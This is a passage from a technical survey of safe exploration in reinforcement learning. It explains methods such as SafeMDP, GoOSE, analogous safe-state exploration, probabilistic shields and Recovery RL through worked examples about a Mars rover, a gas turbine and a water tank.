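| Safety level δ | entropy reduction | planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| no constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

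The unconstrained explorer soon got stuck in a crater. Even the most cautious rover learned more than twice as much, and the one with δ = 0.70 learned eleven times as much. Setting δ = 1 was impossible because the rover could never be completely sure of the heights. Moldovan and Abbeel also tried the constraint without the correction term, as if the average world were the real one. At δ = 0.98 this did as badly as no constraint, so the problem with averaging arises in experiments as well as in theory.

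These results show that an explorer can lose more by getting stuck than by being careful. They do not show how accurate the safety levels are, because Moldovan and Abbeel report what the rovers learned but not how often each one became unable to return. The entropy figures also come from a single stretch of terrain and have no margins of error, so the size of the differences may not hold elsewhere.

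### How much the agent must know in advance

The main objection is that the method needs a detailed prior belief about the environment. Dai argues that this contradicts the idea of learning from ignorance, and that avoiding so many risks is too conservative for an agent that can adapt. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) credit Moldovan and Abbeel with the only earlier method they know of for learning safely when transitions are random and unknown, but object that the agent must know from the start how to calculate the transitions from visible features of the states. The Mars rover, for example, does not know all the heights, but it knows exactly which slopes it can climb.

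The agent needs some such knowledge. In Kosoy's example of two worlds that look the same, an agent without it can't be sure that even its first action is safe. Roderick and colleagues give their agent an initial set of safe actions and a measure of how similar different actions are. Moldovan and Abbeel's belief has a similar purpose. It can link the uncertainty about different states, so the agent learns about a slope by looking at it or by driving on similar ground. Most earlier methods treated each state's uncertainty as independent, which is simpler to compute but means the agent can learn about a danger only by encountering it.

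A more serious weakness is that the guarantee holds only under the agent's beliefs. If soft sand stops the real rover on a slope of 4 degrees, its true chance of getting home may be far below δ. The formula does not account for this risk because the model assigns zero probability to the rover getting stuck there.

### Too much caution and too little

Moldovan and Abbeel found that the correction is about twice as large as it needs to be. When a single unknown fact decides whether the way back is open, as in the grid example, the method's estimate of the probability of failure is double the true value. A designer who would accept a true risk of 10 percent could then set δ to 0.8. Setting δ lower to compensate is harder to justify on complicated routes, where the exact factor varies. If the way home has 20 uncertain passages, each independently blocked with probability 0.03, the agent gets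 through with probability 0.97²⁰, or 54 percent. The method's bound is 1 − 20 × 0.06 = −0.2, which would rule out the trip at any safety level.

The method can also allow a total risk above 1 − δ, because the agent gets a new home and a new risk allowance at every step. Suppose each of 50 moves has an independent 2 percent chance of cutting off the way back. Each move can satisfy a constraint with δ = 0.98, but the way back to the original home stays open with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. The threshold in Leave No Trace has the same weakness. Roderick and colleagues avoid it by requiring safety over the agent's whole lifetime.

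The problem does not arise when δ = 1, because a chain of reversible moves is itself reversible. When δ is lower, the designer would have to set one risk allowance for the whole mission and deduct from it each risk the agent takes. The definition of a δ-safe policy is compatible with this because it covers a complete plan up to the recall, and the extra risk comes from replanning.

### The cost of planning

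The agent solves a large linear program at every step. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) calls this computationally demanding even for small state spaces. At 5.9 seconds per step, planning the 15,000 steps on Mars takes about 24 hours, compared with 7 hours without the constraint. Moldovan and Abbeel's measured times were three to seven times those of the unconstrained explorer, although they describe their method as almost as efficient as planning in a known environment.

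Whether this is too slow depends on the application. Six seconds is short for a rover that would otherwise wait at least 16 minutes for instructions, but far too long for a helicopter in flight. The number of states is a harder limit. In the workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel estimated that an efficient program could handle 10,000 states or more, but a robot arm with six joints and ten positions per joint has a million.

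Later methods have reduced the computation needed for planning by assuming more about the environment. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, still require a way back from every state the agent enters. Their method updates its estimates in constant time after each observation, and they also tested it on Martian terrain data. But they assume that the result of every action is known exactly in advance, and that only the safety and reward of each state are uncertain. This avoids the uncertainty about where actions lead that makes Moldovan and Abbeel's problem hard.

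### Getting home and regaining reward

Dai also objects that returning to a state is not the same as regaining reward. For example, a robot that must be able to return to a state where the coffee is black can never add cream.

One reply is that the ability to return home protects reward, though it is not the only way to do so. Once home, an agent can do whatever it could have done at the start. In a known world without negative rewards, an agent that can get home with probability δ can therefore still achieve, on average, at least δ times the best long-run reward available from home. For the rover on the plain, this minimum equals the best attainable average, 0.0875. The constraint excludes some harmless changes but limits the loss from harmful ones. A designer who cannot yet specify the rewards can still use it, since it does not depend on them.

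Moldovan and Abbeel can also meet the objection within their framework, which allows other constraints of the same form. The designer can require the expected total reward to stay above some minimum. Their workshop paper gives the example of a chemical plant that must earn enough to cover its costs while experimenting with its settings. For a robot that serves coffee, such a constraint would permit adding cream but rule out breaking the only cup. The designer then has to specify the rewards correctly in advance, and the agent needs a belief about them.

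Like ergodicity, the ability to return home does not limit the damage the agent does while away, unless the designer's states record that damage. Moldovan and Abbeel also let the designer limit the probability of leaving a given set of safe states or set a deadline for the return, and combine several such constraints.

More recent work often includes the safety of the route in the definition of return. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) considers robots whose movements are partly random, such as a rover that skids on sand. It counts a state as safe only if the robot is guaranteed to be able to return to its initial safe set without passing through an unsafe state, however the random movements turn out. The guarantee and the safe route both make this condition stricter than Moldovan and Abbeel's, but the robot must know the probabilities of its movements in advance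 and has to learn only which states are dangerous.

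## Learning which states are safe to enter and leave

Moldovan and Abbeel's method is slow because the agent has to plan its way back without knowing where its actions lead. Turchetta and colleagues' 2016 algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the agent knows exactly where every action leads, but not which states are dangerous. The agent can then find a way back by searching a known map of the states, and only has to learn which states are safe.

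Each state s has a number r(s) that measures its safety, such as the firmness of the ground under a rover. The agent must never enter a state where r(s) is below a threshold h. It can measure r in its current state, with some error.

### Predicting safety from nearby states

If the agent could learn about a state only by entering it, it would have to enter dangerous ones. SafeMDP avoids this by assuming that r changes gradually. It uses the Lipschitz condition

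|r(s) − r(s′)| ≤ L · d(s, s′)

where d is the distance between two states and L is a constant that the designer knows. If L is 1 per cell and r is 1.3 here, it is at least 0.3 in the next cell.

Kosoy's two look-alike worlds don't satisfy this assumption, because nothing in them indicates which action is fatal. The assumption fits slopes and soft ground, which usually become more dangerous gradually, but not a mine under level sand, unless the rover has a sensor that detects the mine before the rover reaches it.

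Because measurements contain errors, the agent also needs a margin around each estimate. SafeMDP computes this margin using a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The process gives r(s) a normal distribution in every state, and a formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values in any two states are correlated. The correlation is usually stronger between closer states, so a measurement in one state also changes the estimates for its neighbors.

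Suppose that r has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 everywhere before any measurement, and the agent measures 1.3 in one state without error. In a state whose correlation with the measured one is 0.9, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. In a state with correlation 0.5, the estimate is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Subtracting two standard deviations gives a lower bound on r of about 0.30 in the more correlated state and −1.08 in the other. If the threshold is 0, only the more correlated state looks safe.

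### Three conditions for entering a state

Let S be a set of states that the agent already knows it can safely enter and leave, and suppose it knows r there to within an error ε. SafeMDP uses three operators:

- R_safe(S) contains S and every state s for which some s′ in S satisfies r(s′) − ε − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h. The agent can classify these states as safe without visiting them.
- R_reach(S) contains S and every state that the agent can enter from S with one action.
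- R_ret(A, S) contains S and every state in A from which one action leads into S. Applying this operator again and again gives R̄_ret(A, S), the states from which the agent can get back to S in any number of steps without leaving A on the way.

The agent may enter only the states that meet all three conditions:

R(S) = R_safe(S) ∩ R_reach(S) ∩ R̄_ret(R_safe(S), S)

The last term requires the entire return path to stay within states the agent has classified as safe. After measuring r in the new states, the agent applies R to the enlarged set and repeats these steps until the set stops growing.

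### Six cells in a row

Suppose a rover starts in the first of six cells in a row. It can stay where it is or move one cell left or right, with one exception. A ledge separates cells 4 and 5, so the rover can drop from 4 to 5 but cannot climb back. The threshold is 0, L is 1, and measurements are exact. The rover does not know these values in advance:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
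| r | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

The set then grows as follows.

| After measuring | classified as safe | reachable in one step | safe way back | may enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cell 1 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| cell 2 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| cell 3 | 1–5 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| cell 4 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–4 | 1–4 |

The value of 2.2 in cell 3 is high enough to establish that cells up to two steps away are safe, so the rover classifies cell 5 as safe before it can get there. The rover could drop from cell 4 into cell 5, but the only exit from cell 5 leads to cell 6, so the set stops growing at four cells.

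Even if cell 6 were firm and a road led from it back to cell 1, the rover would not enter cell 5, because it must establish that the whole way back is safe before it leaves. Its best possible evidence about cell 6 is the measurement in cell 4, which guarantees only 1.5 − 2 = −0.5.

How far the rover can explore also depends on the size of the error. With an error of 0.2, it would still find all four cells. With an error of 0.4, it could establish only that r is at least 0.9 in cell 1. That bound is too low to show that cell 2 is safe, so the rover would never leave its starting cell.

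### The algorithm and its guarantee

SafeMDP repeats four steps:

1. It computes the interval μ(s) ± √β σ(s) for every state, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation from the Gaussian process and β sets the degree of caution. It keeps only the part that overlaps with all earlier intervals, so the safe set never shrinks.
2. It applies the three conditions, with the lower end of the interval in place of r(s′) − ε.
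3. It lists the expanders, the safe states where a measurement at the upper end of the interval would let it classify a new state as safe.
4. It sends the agent to the expander with the widest interval, by the shortest safe route, and measures r there.

It stops when no expander has an interval wider than ε.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters a state where r is below h. After a finite number of measurements, its safe set also includes every state that the expansion with error ε would find, and all the states in the set are ones that an expansion with exact measurements would find. The agent therefore explores the whole safely reachable region, up to accuracy ε.

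The safety part of the proof considers each state as it is added to the set. If all intervals contain the true values, r in the new state is at least the lower bound in some earlier state minus L times the distance between them, and this difference is at least h. An error is therefore possible only if some interval doesn't contain the true value, and β is large enough to keep the total probability of this, over all states and times, below δ. In Moldovan and Abbeel's method, by contrast, δ applies separately at each step.

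The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The agent knows the transitions, and each action has only one possible outcome.
- The safety function is smooth, and the designer knows L and a bound on how much r can vary relative to the kernel.
- The agent starts in a set of safe states and can get from any of them to any other without leaving the set. A single state where it can wait is enough.

The last assumption makes the starting set a small communicating process, even if the whole environment is not communicating. SafeMDP preserves this property as the set grows, so the agent can always travel between any two states in its safe set.

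The theorem requires extremely wide confidence intervals. It sets β to 2B + 300γₜ log³(t/δ), where B is the bound on r's variation and γₜ is the most information that t measurements can give about r. For δ = 0.05 and γₜ = 1, β is above 8,000 at the first measurement, so the interval extends about 90 standard deviations in each direction. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2 in their experiment.

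### Mars at one-meter resolution

They tested SafeMDP on a 120-by-70-meter area of real Martian terrain, with a hill that the rover cannot climb and a crater that it can enter but not leave. Each state is a one-meter square, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's earlier Mars experiment used 20-meter squares. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the safety threshold allows only 25 degrees, a rise of 47 centimeters per meter. Since a slope can be safe to descend and unsafe to climb, r has to depend on the action as well as the state. The algorithm therefore gives each action an extra state between its start and its destination.

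Each method ran for 525 iterations or until the rover first attempted an unsafe move.

| Method | result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area |
| without expanders | stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
| without the return condition | soon got stuck, with no safe path to its next target |
| without the safety threshold | crossed the rim of the crater and attempted an unsafe move |
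| random exploration | attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

Turchetta and colleagues conclude that neither the safety threshold nor the return condition is enough alone. The threshold doesn't stop the rover from driving down into the crater, because the descent breaks no limit on climbing. The return condition alone doesn't stop it either, because the rover's map represents Mars as flat and so shows a way back from everywhere. The map shows the crater as a trap only after the rover has removed the unsafe climbs from it.

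The theorem does not cover this run. Besides using the smaller β, Turchetta and colleagues classified moves directly with the Gaussian process, without the Lipschitz condition, and had to tune the kernel to get both safety and good exploration. They also tested on only one stretch of terrain.

### Exploring on the way to a goal

SafeMDP is designed to map the entire safe region, which is wasteful if the agent only needs to reach a particular goal. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), an add-on for algorithms that have no safety constraint. The original algorithm proposes a goal, and GoOSE determines whether the agent may go there.

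GoOSE keeps a pessimistic set of states that meet the three conditions even if r is as low as the data allow, and an optimistic set of states that could meet them if r is as high as the data allow. If the goal is in the pessimistic set, the agent goes there. Otherwise, it measures r in safe states where the measurements could help determine whether the states on the way to the goal are safe. If the goal drops out of the optimistic set, the unsafe algorithm has to propose another. In the row of six cells, GoOSE would give up cell 6 as a goal after one measurement, because the map shows no way back over the ledge.

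GoOSE also needs fewer iterations because it repeats the expansion until it can add no more states, and only then takes the next measurement. If the lower bound at each state in a row of 100 is high enough to show that the next state is safe, SafeMDP needs 99 iterations to add them all, and GoOSE needs one.

GoOSE has essentially the same assumptions and worst-case guarantee as SafeMDP, but it typically needs much less measurement, travel and computation. On 800 artificial grids, SafeMDP needed about 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE. In 64 tasks on maps of Mars, GoOSE found its first safe path with 30 percent of SafeMDP's measurements, 13 percent of its travel and 38 percent of its computing time per iteration. SEO, an earlier method that minimizes travel, needed under 1 percent of SafeMDP's travel but five times its computing time per iteration, and it may fail to find a safe path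 even when one exists.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) raises a related objection to methods that finish expanding the safe set before pursuing the task. These methods' guarantees allow arbitrarily poor performance during exploration, as long as the final policy is good. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, instead combines the task with bonuses for exploration and expansion in a single objective.

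### Practicing on a lower rope

SafeMDP and GoOSE require the agent to know where its actions lead. Roderick and colleagues remove this requirement with Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), an algorithm that learns transition probabilities in safe states and applies them to similar states that may be dangerous. They compare this to practicing on a tightrope a few feet above the ground before walking one between two skyscrapers.

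The designer has to supply the analogy. For an action a in state s on the practice rope and an action ã in state s̃ on the real one, a function α matches each next state s′ with its counterpart, and a number Δ limits the total difference in probabilities:

Σ |p(s′ | s, a) − p(α(s′) | s̃, ã)| ≤ Δ

where the sum runs over all s′. If the walker moves in exactly the same way on both ropes, Δ is 0.

Before ASE takes an action, it must identify every state the action could lead to. A transition that has never been observed may still be possible, so Roderick and colleagues assume a known lower bound τ on the probability of every possible transition. If τ is 0.01, the probability of never observing a given possible transition is at most 5 percent after 300 tries and at most 0.004 percent after 1,000.

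They also assume that each new state–action pair on the way back has a safe counterpart with Δ at most τ/4. So if a fall is impossible on the practice rope, its probability on the real rope is at most τ/4. Since no possible transition is that unlikely, the fall must be impossible on the real rope too.

The agent knows from the start which actions are immediately dangerous, but has to learn which earlier ones make danger unavoidable. It switches between three policies:

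- The goal policy pursues reward under optimistic guesses, much like UCRL2. The agent follows it only if every action it expects to take on the way is in its safe set.
- Otherwise, the exploration policy visits safe states whose counterparts lie on a possible way back from the next uncertain step toward the goal.
- When the route has become safe but the agent is somewhere else, the switching policy takes it back to the route.

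Roderick and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. The number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than the best safe policy is at most polynomial in quantities such as the number of states and 1/τ. A safe policy here is one that always keeps a guaranteed, danger-free way back to the starting set.

This bound also requires that the agent can travel between states in a communicating region in polynomial time. A random walk with equal chances of going left and right meets this assumption, because it needs only about n² steps to get n cells away. Roderick and colleagues mistakenly cite it as an exception, stating that it needs exponentially many steps. A walk that tends to drift backward would violate the assumption.

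They tested ASE on a grid of islands surrounded by dangerous states and on a simple platform game with sand, ice and concrete. The table shows the average number of unsafe states each learner encountered. MBIE is the optimistic learner that ASE builds on, and all the learners could use the analogies.

| Learner | islands | platform game |
|---|---|---|
| ASE | 0 | 0 |
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-MAX | 5,016 | 542 |
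| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |

Versions of R-MAX and ε-greedy that stayed within the safe set also avoided all unsafe states, but they took many more poor actions than ASE before they learned the task.

ASE's safety depends on the analogy being correct. If the wind is stronger between the towers than near the ground and Δ does not allow for this, the agent can be confident that the high rope is safe when it is not, and it will not discover the mistake by practicing on the low rope.

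### Assumptions that newer methods drop

Murali and colleagues drop the bound on how much r varies relative to the kernel, though they still need L. They replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements within a distance λ of each state. On a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain, exploration took 0.79 seconds and the rover entered no unsafe states, while a method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and entered one. But averaging over nearby states adds up to Lλ to the margin of error, no matter how many measurements the agent takes, so their method expands the safe set more cautiously and needs more iterations.

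Shinde and colleagues drop the assumption that each action has only one outcome. To guarantee that the robot can return, they require every safe state to have an action that might bring it closer to its safe set and cannot take it to a state with no safe way back. Repeated attempts then bring the robot back with probability 1, for the same reason that an absorbing chain eventually reaches an absorbing state. They tested this in 80 trials in which the robot moved as intended 35 percent of the time and otherwise slid diagonally. Their method reached the goal every time without violating the safety limit, while an adapted version of GoOSE violated it in 65 percent of trials.

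The version for continuous spaces drops the guarantee of return to keep the computation manageable. In 425 runs, it reached the goal 70 percent of the time and violated the limit 7 percent of the time, compared with 42 and 50 percent for the adapted GoOSE.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumptions that the transitions are known and the set of states is finite. The agent, such as a drone, knows where the obstacles are but not exactly how it will move. It follows only plans that avoid the obstacles and end in a known safe set under every model of its movement that fits the data. Under at least one of these models, the plan must also pass through a state where the agent would learn something. If the agent reaches that state, it learns what it intended to, and if it ends up elsewhere, the deviation shows where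 that model was wrong.

The agent always has a way back but seldom needs to use it, because it can make a new plan before completing the return. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, in finite time, the agent finds a nearly optimal policy among the safe policies it can reach by gradually changing ones it already knows to be safe. It cannot discover a safe policy if every gradual path to that policy passes through unsafe ones.

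The table compares what each method has to know in advance.

| Method | where actions lead | which states are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP, GoOSE | known exactly | learned |
| Murali and colleagues | known exactly | learned |
| Shinde and colleagues | probabilities known | learned |
| ASE | learned through analogies | immediate dangers known |
| Prajapat and colleagues | learned | known |

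None of these methods learns from experience both where a step leads and what is dangerous there. An agent that knew neither would have to estimate both to judge whether a step is safe, and errors in one estimate could hide errors in the other.

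## Calculating the probability of failure and the loss of options

The methods in the last two sections let an agent go only where it can come back, or probably can. A designer can instead list the states that count as failure and calculate how likely the agent is to reach one. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, write V_min(s) for the lowest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching a failure state from s, and V_max(s) for the highest. Both are 1 in a failure state. In every other state,

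V_min(s) = min over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) V_min(s′)

V_max(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) V_max(s′)

where the sums run over all next states s′. If each state has only one action, both are ordinary absorption probabilities.

Suppose the rover can wait at base or drive out. On the plain it can retreat, which always takes it back to base, or drive on. Driving on takes it to base with probability 0.7, leaves it on the plain with probability 0.2, and takes it onto the crater's wall with probability 0.1. The wall is loose sand, so whatever the rover does there, it slides for three steps and hits the bottom. Only hitting the bottom counts as failure.

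V_min is 1 on the wall. Writing b and p for V_min at base and on the plain, we get

b = min(b, p) and p = min(b, 0.7b + 0.2p + 0.1)

Any b = p between 0 and 1 solves these equations, and the correct solution is the smallest. We can find it by starting with 0 in every state outside the failure set and applying the equations repeatedly. After n rounds, the values are the lowest probabilities of failing within n steps. For the rover, b and p stay at 0 because it can always wait or retreat. The same method gives a V_max of 1 in both places because a rover that always drives on eventually slides.

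Failure is unavoidable where V_min is 1, and one can find these states without knowing the exact probabilities. Feinberg and Yang's procedure finds the states where V_min is 0, from which the agent can avoid failure forever. V_min is 1 exactly where no route leads to such a state without passing through failure. All other states have values between 0 and 1. For example, if the retreat slipped onto the wall with probability 0.01, V_min on the plain would be 0.01.

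Calculating probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 takes linear programming or repeated updates. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall point out in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that methods with strict guarantees often rely on linear programming, which limits the size of the problems they can handle. The paper presents a method that scales better.

### Doomed states that look good

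An agent can be doomed while its rewards are still high. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in the control of gas turbines. They use these terms:

- A transition is fatal if its reward is below a threshold τ.
- A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow.
- A state is critical if it is not supercritical but has an action that is fatal or might lead to a supercritical state.
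- All other states are safe.

For the rover, the wall is supercritical, the plain is critical and base is safe. A state is supercritical if V_min is above 0, so failure doesn't have to be certain. If the rover could slip while retreating, the plain would also be supercritical, even if the rover could still get home 99 times out of 100.

In the simulated turbine, the agent can raise or lower the fuel level f by 0.05 per step or leave it unchanged. The combustion chamber hums, and at each step the humming h becomes 2fh or f/5, whichever is larger, so it grows whenever f is above 0.5. More fuel increases the reward and heavy humming reduces it. A reward below −1 counts as damage.

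Suppose the fuel level is 0.9 and the humming is 4. The step into this state gave a reward of 2.66, more than twice the best policy's average of 1.166. But even if the agent now lowers the fuel as fast as it can, its next two rewards are 1.13 and −2.04, and no other choice of actions avoids the damage.

Hans and colleagues therefore give the agent a backup policy, which takes over in unknown states and leads it back to a known safe area. A policy that maximizes the sum of rewards might accept one fatal step for the sake of later gains. To prevent this, they propose a backup policy that maximizes the lowest reward still to come:

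Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ r(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Before trying an action, the agent also estimates the lowest reward it would receive if it took the action and then followed the backup policy.

They tested two backup policies, a simple controller and a policy learned from 324 steps recorded from a teacher. Neither run had a fatal transition, and the policies learned from the resulting data averaged between 1.132 and 1.166. The learned backup policy was less safe, which made the agent reject some actions unnecessarily and explore a smaller area. The method needs a safe starting state and a controller or teacher that can already recover from dangerous states. Hans and colleagues leave open how to estimate the errors in the agent's safety predictions.

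### Shields

A shield is a program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions, whatever method the agent uses to learn. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds one from a safety rule and a simplified model of what the environment might do, treating the environment as an opponent in a game. The shield allows an action only if the agent can then keep to the rule forever, whatever the opponent does. It can give the agent a list of allowed actions, or let the agent choose and replace the choice if it is unsafe. In the second case the shield has to stay on after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid the unsafe actions.

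Their example is a water tank that holds up to 100 liters and must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, up to 1 liter flows out and, if the valve is open, 1 to 2 liters flow in. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 liters. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds 4 liters, enough to last three seconds without inflow.

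This shield doesn't need probabilities, and it blocks an action only if the action could lead to breaking the rule in some environment that fits the model. But it counts every possible failure, however unlikely. If the rover had a one-in-a-million chance of slipping as it retreated, the shield would never let it leave base.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore allow some risk. Let v(a) be the lowest probability of failure the agent can still achieve after action a, and let v\* be the smallest of these values in the present state. The shield allows a if

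δ · v(a) ≤ v\*

The shield allows only the safest actions at δ = 1 and every action at δ = 0. Because the rule compares ratios, its strictness varies widely between states. Where a perfectly safe action exists, v\* is 0 and the shield blocks every action that carries any risk, for any δ above 0. Where the safest action fails with probability 0.3, a shield with δ = 0.5 allows actions that fail with probability up to 0.6.

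In tests on the video game Pac-Man and simulated warehouse robots, shielded agents needed orders of magnitude fewer training episodes. Jansen and colleagues kept the calculation manageable by modeling only the parts of the environment that matter for safety. They still needed a model of how the ghosts or other robots move, which they learned from observations in similar, smaller settings.

For simulated environments, software can generate the model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that builds one automatically from a grid world. Before training, the tool runs a single calculation to find the lowest probability of reaching lava.

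### Why small risks add up

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an absolute limit. Its shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. If no action meets this limit, the shield allows only actions whose probability of staying safe is within a margin κ of the highest.

Like the threshold in Leave No Trace, θ limits the risk of each action but not the total risk. If θ is 0.1 and the rover's retreat is reliable, the shield lets the rover drive on every time, until it ends up in the crater. The calculation assumes that the rover will act as safely as possible after the present step, but the rover keeps driving on instead.

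Jansen and colleagues' shields have the same problem. Heck and colleagues show with a small example that these shields do not guarantee any limit on the total probability of failure. A shield can solve the problem for the rover by counting how many times the rover drives on. If the shield allows this only twice in the rover's lifetime, the total probability of failure is at most 1 − 0.9², or 0.19.

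Counting does not solve the problem in general. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on the total probability of failure and leave every safe policy unchanged. In their example, the limit is 0.5, and the agent arrives in one of two states with equal probability. Each state has a safe action and a fatal one. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one state stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. When the agent is about to take the fatal action in the first state, the shield can't observe what the agent would have done in the second, so it can't tell which of these policies the agent is following.

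Calculating the shield therefore requires an assumption about the situations that did not occur. Under the worst-case assumption, the shield stays within the limit, but in the experiments of Heck and colleagues it allowed only what a classical shield would allow. A shield based on the best case blocks just a few clearly dangerous actions and gives a weaker guarantee. Heck and colleagues also construct shields that always stay within the limit and allow more as they process more recorded histories, though this may take a great many histories.

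All these guarantees depend on the model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows for errors in a learned model by representing each transition probability as an interval and calculating with the least favorable values. If the estimated interval for the chance of sliding is 0.05 to 0.2, the shield uses 0.2.

### Learning the risk from examples

For a robot that sees the world through a camera, nobody can list all the states and transitions. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a neural network to estimate the risk instead. It estimates

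Q_risk(s, a) = E[C(s₀) + γ_risk C(s₁) + γ_risk² C(s₂) + …]

where s₀ is the present state, C is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, and each episode ends at the first failure. A task policy proposes actions. If the estimated risk of an action is above a threshold, a recovery policy, trained to minimize the risk, acts in its place.

Unlike V_min, Q_risk describes how the agent currently behaves, including its recovery policy, and it discounts later failures. A failure that is certain to happen in k steps counts as γ_risk^k. In one task, γ_risk was 0.85 and the threshold was 0.35. Since 0.85⁶ is about 0.38 and 0.85⁷ is about 0.32, an accurate estimate would trigger recovery at most six steps before such a failure. If failure is already unavoidable seven steps before it happens, recovery starts too late.

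In that task, a simulated robot arm had to lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it. The agent started with 20,000 recorded transitions, 363 of which contained failures. In 95 to 98 percent of the failures during learning, the recovery policy was already active, so the agent had detected the danger but could not prevent the failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the agent could call a person when the recovery policy activates. However, on a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles, the recovery policy was not active during any of the failures, so this safeguard would not have helped.

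The Recovery RL paper compares methods by dividing the number of successes by the number of failures, after adding 1 to each. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks and 3 times on the real robot, where each method had only three runs.

The method doesn't need a model or a list of dangerous states, but it does need examples of failure. On the block task, 1,000 recorded transitions were enough. At the same failure rate, about 18 of these would be failures. Someone can produce that many by toppling blocks under supervision, but this approach isn't practical for rovers because it would destroy about 18 of them.

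### Doom that shows itself quickly

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) assumes that failure always follows soon after it becomes unavoidable. Its example is a car going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. The driver only needs to look as far ahead as the car takes to stop.

In the environments considered, each action has only one possible outcome. The designer marks the failure states but doesn't have to know which other states are doomed. The assumption is that there is a number H such that, from any doomed state, every sequence of actions leads to failure within H steps. For the rover on the wall, H is 3.

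This makes it possible to calculate a sufficient penalty. Suppose the agent receives −C at every step after a failure. An action that leads to a doomed state can earn at most r_max per step for H steps, followed by −C forever. A safe action can earn at least r_min forever. The safe action is therefore always better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty C must exceed 0.11 when H is 10, 1.7 when H is 100, and about 23,000 when H is 1,000. Because the necessary penalty grows exponentially with H, slow failures, such as a leak that gradually drains a battery, require a much larger penalty. They also require the agent to predict much further ahead.

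Thomas and colleagues tested this on four simulated walking and running robots, with five runs for each method. Failure meant falling over or, for a robot cheetah, touching the ground with its head. The agent learned a model of its own movements and used it to simulate 10 steps ahead, with γ = 0.99. Its rewards were similar to or higher than those of four methods that do not use such a model, including a version of Recovery RL, and it had far fewer failures. Larger penalties reduced failures further but slowed learning.

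The theoretical guarantee requires a model whose predictions always include the true next state, and a learner does not have such a model at the start. In the experiments, the agent first took random actions to collect data. It also averaged over several models, because planning for the worst of their predictions made it too cautious to explore well.

An appendix extends the argument to random outcomes. The agent should then avoid any action after which its lowest possible probability of failure is at least p. The extension requires every such action to lead to failure within H steps with probability at least q. For rewards between 0 and 1, a sufficient penalty exists only if qγᴴ is greater than p. No action can then have a risk just above p, so the extension works only if every action is either clearly safe or clearly dangerous.

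### Penalizing lost options

So far, the designer has had to specify what counts as failure, or at least recognize it. Someone who asks a robot to carry a box across a room may not think to mention the vase in its way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, propose a penalty for making states harder to reach, whatever those states are. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

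R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ_r^N]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and the term is 0 if it never arrives. With γ_r = 1, this is V_max with y in place of the failure set. The penalty compares the agent's state s with a baseline state s′:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ over y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

This is the average loss of reachability over all |S| states. The agent receives its normal reward minus β times d.

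A strict rule that the agent must be able to return to its starting state would forbid it from breaking eggs to make an omelette. A penalty lets the agent break the eggs if the reward is large enough, but still gives it a reason to walk around a vase rather than knock it over.

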